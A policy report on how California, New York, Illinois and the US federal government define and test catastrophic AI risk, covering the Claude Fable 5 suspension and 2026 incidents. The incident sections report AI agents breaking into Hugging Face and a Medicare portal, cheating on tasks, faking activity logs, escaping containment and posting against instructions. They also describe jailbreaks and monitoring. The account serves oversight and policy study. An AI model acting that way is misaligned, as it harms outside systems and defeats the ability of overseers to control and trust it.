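| Invented case | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives an extremist expert help in making a nerve agent, and one attack kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, help with a chemical weapon | Yes |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice contributes to 500 deaths in separate conversations | Only if the deaths are added together | No | No | No |
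| Over ten years, employers replace two million workers with AI | No deaths, and lost wages are doubtful as "property" | No | No | No |

The nerve-agent attack counts because of the weapon as well as the death toll. If the model had helped the same person build an ordinary bomb that killed 60 people, the attack would not count, because the weapons clause covers only CBRN weapons and the murder clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The second limit would probably also exclude a cyberattack on a hospital network in which a criminal directed the model at every step.

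The 500 deaths are ten times the threshold, but the single-incident condition rules them out. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that releasing a faulty model was one incident with 500 victims. That argument would still fail because the law covers only certain conduct, and bad medical advice is not help with a weapon, an escape from control, or one of the four crimes. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death have to rely on other laws.

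Job losses fail every part of the definition, and the list of conduct is the hardest part to satisfy. Even if a new model put a whole industry out of business in a day and made billions of dollars' worth of equipment useless, it would have done so through lawful work, which is not on the list. Legislators knew about this harm, since the Assembly committee's analysis named workforce displacement, bias and unreliable answers among the risks that had already had real effects.

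### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its computing and revenue thresholds. MultiState reported in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

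Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
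| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's most important addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office before operating a frontier model in the state, and they must pay the office's costs. The office can also write rules and may consider requiring more reporting. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can recommend new definitions of which models and companies the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them.

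Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the rules. But a developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass the audit.

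Dougherty (2026) reported from the Illinois signing that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers would want to make a separate model for the rest of the country, so the laws are likely to influence releases nationwide.

### The case for a narrow definition

A numerical threshold makes it easier for a developer planning its tests to decide which harms count as catastrophic. A chemical attack with 60 victims counts, while a biased hiring tool doesn't. Under the EU's definition, whether the hiring tool counts would be debatable.

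The Assembly committee explained the choice of conduct by "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools. A search engine can find articles about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might guide someone through making a pathogen, which used to take an expert. Only a few companies build models that can do this, so it makes sense to place the duty on them. Job losses depend much more on employers, schools and governments, and a developer couldn't learn how to prevent them by testing a model before release. This reasoning is weaker for the 500 deaths, because a developer can test for bad medical advice and change the model.

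A short list is also easy to comply with, particularly for companies that already publish system cards. The Reason Foundation, which favours light regulation, argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that disclosure leaves room for experiment and gives legislators evidence for later rules. It praises this approach for dealing with demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That may prove true of later rules, but it's an odd description of the law's definition of catastrophe, which covers mostly hypothetical disasters and leaves out bias and bad advice, both well documented by 2025.

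### The case against

The single-incident condition treats the same number of deaths differently depending on whether they occur in one incident or many. Developers might prevent more deaths by improving a widely used chatbot's medical answers than by making a very unlikely attack slightly less likely, but SB 53 gives them a legal reason to assess only the attack.

Applying these numbers before release also requires judgment. A developer has to estimate the chance that its model will contribute to such an event, and then decide whether that chance is "material". The law sets no probability for this, so two companies could get the same test results and reach opposite conclusions without either of them breaking the law.

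The computing threshold may become outdated too. The Reason Foundation estimates that training efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match the abilities of a model just over the threshold 32 months later with a quarter of the computing, well below 10²⁶ calculations. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold.

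*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects to the lack of checking. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

### What the first year showed

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face. A senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

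SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

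Under the law's wording, however, California could have argued that the fourth category applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, and Mission Local reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The numerical thresholds did not settle the question, though the state's officials may still have been right, since they would also have had to show the higher catastrophic risk.

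*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a first step. In the report's account, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims. The report notes that risks that seemed hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and get into outside databases. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the state learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

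This is a sensible list, but it implies that the "verify" half is unfinished. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public can't easily find out, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. The Carnegie report is also not wholly detached, since one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped the law and now works at Anthropic.

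### California's move towards compulsory audits

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

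The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would make outside testing compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state, not the companies, would set minimum standards. It would also receive reports of more kinds of incident, and could order a shutdown in an emergency or limit the use of AI to design its own successors. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following a weak framework of its own. The proposals need legislation to become binding.

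Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Another bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing that developers spend on AI research and set a minimum for their spending on safety and security.

None of the changes the governor's office listed would alter the definition of catastrophic risk. An auditor might check a developer's tests for nerve agents far more thoroughly than anyone does now and still have no reason to ask about the 500 deaths, unless the state included such harm in its minimum standards.

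## United States federal tests for hacking ability and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

No federal law defines catastrophe and makes developers report how they assess it, as California's does. Federal officials test unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026, President Donald Trump set up a formal review of new models based on one harm, hacking. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and Anthropic had to take Claude Fable 5 off the market.

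### CAISI's voluntary agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 under its original name, the AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

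By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The agreements rely on developers to act on the results.

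CAISI focuses on national security. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among the risks CAISI assesses. CAISI also worked with the testing company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale announced in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful substance or a dangerous one.

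Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results measure what models know and when they refuse, but not how much a beginner would gain from using them. In biology, that gain turned out to be far smaller in the laboratory than on a computer.

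CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

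### From Claude Mythos to an executive order

The Trump administration had firmly opposed AI safety measures until the spring of 2026. It began to reconsider after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In late April, the White House's cyber office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss security concerns about Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing whether the Pentagon should test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

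Some officials wanted to go further and give the government a formal role in vetting every new model. Others wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which drew on New York Times reporting. The government largely adopted the second approach.

Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the signing after technology executives had arrived at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). He said he was worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the earlier version allowed up to 90 days for government review and the final one cut this to 30.

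The delay led to a shorter review, which had always been voluntary, but little else seems to have changed. An editor's note in Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. But both the May draft and the signed order rule out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

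### What the order of 2 June allows

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides how well a model must do on the benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model".

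A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The two sides also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so they can strengthen essential services against attack. Elsewhere, the order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better access to such tools.

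The order counts the 30 days back from release to the other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could begin in early September, and the banks would have a month to repair their software before the public release. If the developer gave everyone the model on the same day, the two readings would give the same dates.

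The government can't refuse a release under this order. A developer may decline to take part, or take part, get an alarming result and launch anyway. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or prior approval. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) nevertheless considers it important that the government is building classified benchmarks and a managed review period. A later president or Congress could make an existing review compulsory far more easily than create a new one.

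The order also moved the central decision, about the threshold, away from CAISI and gave it to the NSA. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The order, issued a month later, made NIST one of several bodies that the lead agencies had to consult.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but declined to describe the result, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

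The public knows the framework's contents only from people who attended the meeting, whose account Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which people can download and run themselves. Officials from several agencies share the review. Models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

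Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. This avoids the weakness of GPT-4's replication test in 2023, which used an earlier version. But testing a nearly finished model leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find, and a developer with a launch date has more reason to resist a delay.

There is little evidence of the framework being used. In August, an NSA official would not tell Defense One (2026) whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. On 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies also had to work from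 memory because officials had not let them photograph the final document.

### Claude Fable 5 from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and before the agencies had written the framework. It gave the less protected Mythos 5 to a few partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

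The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence by the time the company published its statement.

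Anthropic complied but objected. It had warned at launch that nobody could build perfect safeguards and that people would probably find narrow ways around Fable 5's. It argued that recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly every new model in the industry. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

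Anthropic then tried to reproduce the findings with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything in the Amazon report. The company had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In its view, the weakness affected only requests within that margin.

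Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported method more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers consider both "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the purpose of the directive is unclear, because the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted it. CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account.

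On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to a group of American organisations it had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This criterion is vaguer than any threshold in Anthropic's system card.

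Anthropic also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious new weaknesses and to set aside computing power for government research.

### Why the model passed one judgement and failed the other

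Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a weakness had to be to justify action, though they don't seem to have disagreed much about what the model did. Anthropic expected narrow failures, some of which its system card had already disclosed, and was mainly looking for a universal one. The government acted on a report of a weakness that Anthropic considered narrow, and never published the standard it applied.

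Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and there is a reasonable case for the other side. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model with dangerous hacking skills. An official who learned of a way around them three days after launch couldn't have known how much more it might allow. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the reported results were harmless enough, but it doesn't rule out someone doing more harm with the same method. That uncertainty would justify a short pause for specialists to investigate, but it is a weaker justification for 18 days of controls without a published explanation.

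Federal testers had earlier helped Anthropic probe the safeguards, but they weren't approving the release, and another company's researchers found the problem. The NSA's benchmark would not have helped even if it had been ready, because the order describes a measure of hacking ability, and nobody disputed the model's hacking ability. A classified score could have confirmed that the underlying model was dangerous, but it would not have shown whether the public version was adequately protected.

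With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. Its proposal scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first point because older models could do as much. Officials might have scored it higher, but the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about. A scale still needs a cut-off, and the companies drafting it would have an incentive to make it lenient.

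### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI faced the same pressure before its launch rather than after. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI previewed three versions, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* covers one of them, Sol, in the most detail. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

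The June order gave the White House no way to enforce this request. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. Federal officials can evidently influence a model's release without formal power to license it.

### The case for testing only national-security harms

The best reason to keep federal tests narrow is that the government has special expertise in only some areas. The NSA knows which foreign groups are attacking American networks and how, and it can test a model on systems whose design is secret, which no developer can do. The government has no similar advantage in judging whether a chatbot flatters its users.

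Secrecy also improves the tests. Max Fenkell, a policy executive at Scale, told FedScoop that governments need questions no model has seen, because models learn the widely circulated ones. A developer that knew the NSA's exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Criminals might use detailed results to choose which model to misuse.

If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital needs to repair them before attackers get the same model, so early access to the model is far more useful than a good report afterwards.

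These are good arguments for putting the NSA in charge of hacking tests, but they don't explain why no other federal office is in charge of tests for harms that other specialists understand better.

### What the federal tests leave out

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that the leaked framework doesn't seem to address many core safety concerns (*The new secret White House AI rulebook*). The order supports this objection, because its threshold depends entirely on hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still not be covered. The August framework may be broader, since its reported wording refers to "national security risks" without defining them. CAISI can still examine biology and chemistry under its own agreements.

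Bias and mental health are further outside the order's scope. The White House asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on security grounds, but the order gave officials no reason to look at the model's replies about self-harm, which were worse than its predecessor's in OpenAI's simulated conversations.

Loss of control is a stranger omission, because it overlaps with hacking. A hacking benchmark measures how well a model breaks into systems when testers tell it to, so two models could get the same score even if one always obeyed its operators and the other sometimes attacked a real company by mistake or against instructions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, before the agencies finished the framework, yet Axios found that the final version had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

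Excluding open models leaves another gap. Anthropic says other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The directive had no effect on Kimi K2.7. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

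### Secret rules

Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research organisation, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, which usually wants less regulation, also criticised the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions on important AI decisions when it could have evidence it can verify.

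The arguments for secrecy apply to test questions and perhaps to exact scores, but much less to the rules about which models the government reviews, who reviews them and what happens afterwards. Publishing those rules would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack, and keeping them private favours companies that took part in the discussions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers and those that release open models worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Allies also face uncertainty. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

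CAISI could have offered some outside check, but it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but without published results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

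On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a separate agreement that covers more than hacking. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, accept independent audits and have a board committee at each company review its controls. The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

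## Incidents during testing and internal use in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into outside computer systems while the company was still training or testing them. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the largest break-in. A model can therefore be dangerous before people outside the company get it, but the 30 days for federal review are counted back from release, and developers also do much of their safety testing shortly before release.

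### Why METR thought release was too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts pre-release testing of AI models with crash tests for cars. A carmaker can wait until just before sale to run a crash test, because the main danger is to the people who will ride in the car. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders before its release. Someone might steal it, employees might secretly misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it, such as by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm by employees or the model itself during internal use, and it does little to prevent theft.

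Training is also harder to undo than use. A company can end the risks of customers or staff using a model by withdrawing their access, but a thief can still steal a trained model's files even if nobody is using it.

METR still considered release tests necessary, particularly against misuse by customers. It wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast those abilities before training. It also asked for better security and monitoring inside the company, public rules for decisions about unreleased models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR based these arguments on scenarios in January 2025, but by May 2026 OpenAI had a real case of a model acting against its instructions during training.

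### Where the 2026 incidents happened

| Incident | Stage | Effect outside the company | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Testing, after similar behaviour in training | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Training or testing | An agent read non-public files and created a small test file | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
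| GitHub, a site for sharing code, by July | Testing of a model that some staff were also using | A model published results that it should have kept inside the company | Other users saw the post before OpenAI removed it |
| German wiki, earlier in 2026 | Probably training or testing | Agents left roughly 17,000 posts | Outside researchers reported it on 4 September |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes events that began during training. Agents working on separate tasks had no permission to communicate, and many had no permission to use the internet. On 12 May, one agent used an internal software service to leave a note asking the others for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the same service in July did not know how much the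 agents had been communicating. They had the service repaired and let hacking tests resume.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in those tests. The agents rarely gave up. They set up a new message board, shared what they found and began looking for answers on other companies' computers. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but believed the marking program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so continuing to attack Hugging Face did not raise their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

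By 19 July, the agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alarm about unusual activity finally led staff to investigate, nearly ten weeks after the first note. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

A test timed to public release could not have caught this, because the main model was for internal research only. The hacking tests were part of safety work, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to run them. METR's advice to test earlier therefore carries a risk that its 2025 essay did not discuss. Testing a powerful model for hacking ability is dangerous, so a developer needs strong containment before starting.

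GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Sol had been on general release since 9 July, but the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked. Good test results for the public version would therefore have been weak evidence of how the same model might behave in OpenAI's laboratory.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to research medical spending, a task that didn't call for hacking. The agent had fewer safeguards than public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.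 The practical damage seems to have been small, but the case shows that developers need strict containment even for experiments that don't look dangerous.

### Failures that appeared in staff use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a few employees were already using. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. It also misbehaved in ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed.

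In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public contest it was working on asked entrants to post to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on posting. This one spent an hour finding a way around them, then posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already copied the idea, and several later record-breaking entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, used and credited the idea in its own entry. The post did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't have taken the information back if it had been dangerous.

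OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on its failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, because each step may look acceptable even when the series does not. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything the monitor missed to be minor. It then gave staff limited access again.

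This is good evidence for having a small, closely watched period of internal use. OpenAI drew the same lesson, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". But the company's monitoring was uneven. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the other agents' activity to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who disclosed what

The record of incidents depends on what companies find and choose to report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered the agents' posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. A day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting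 such behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that the events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Because of that resemblance, the posts seem more likely to have come from training or testing than from a customer's use.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A simple count of known incidents would be a poor way to compare developers, because it could make the most open company look the most careless. OpenAI has published far more detail about the Hugging Face incident than most companies publish about any failure.

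### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

OpenAI's written rules had left the gap that METR described, because its April 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. Before the break-in, OpenAI also focused its monitoring on staff use and the most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every experiment in which a model could use tools.

In August, after its first pause in training, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. That is a lot of computing,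 and a developer under pressure might be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company needed to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also driven the agents at Hugging Face. A release review can evidently catch this trait, but only in models that the company plans to release.

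Before training resumed fully, OpenAI moved it into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models escaped from reinforced virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate. The first version of the new containment therefore had holes, though it is much better for a company to find them through its own tests than after they have harmed someone.

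In November, OpenAI set out rules for research, staff use and public release. During research, models stay in isolated environments without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. During staff use, the company monitors the model closely and tests whether it follows its users' intentions. This is close to the minimum METR had asked for 22 months earlier.

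The 35 seconds would have made little difference in July, because nobody knew for days that there was anything to stop. OpenAI also runs the reviews and decides what counts as passing. It wants each decision to be based on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but in September it called such cases an "aspirational north star". Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how strict the new reviews are.

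Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended the company's safety-case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach its thresholds for AI research ability. A model that was skilled at hacking but mediocre at AI research would not trigger that review. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of new models, as it did with Fable 5, and publishes risk reports that METR has reviewed. Wiblin, a podcast host, described a more direct check in May 2026, when a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a hostile Claude could get away with running itself there without permission.

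OpenAI's new rule is the most straightforward of the three because it applies whenever a model moves to staff use. But the Hugging Face and Medicare agents misbehaved before that point, so only better containment and monitoring during training and testing could have stopped them.

### The British Parliament's ten gaps

Governments have mostly left these decisions to developers. Even California, which requires summaries of the risks from internal use, did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in.

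In Britain, a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry on 13 October 2026. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements:

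1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks
2. no legal power to demand access to models
3. no independent check of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use
5. no duty to show evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
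9. poor routes to compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The fourth gap covers the stage at which the 2026 incidents occurred, but the second and sixth gaps matter just as much at that stage. Customers can report misbehavior by a released model, but only the company can see an unreleased one, unless a government has the right to inspect it or be told of its failures.

The UK's AI Security Institute has neither right. It is a research body with no regulatory powers, and it tests models with their developers' agreement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised its work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action if the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The Institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that these limits already affect its work.

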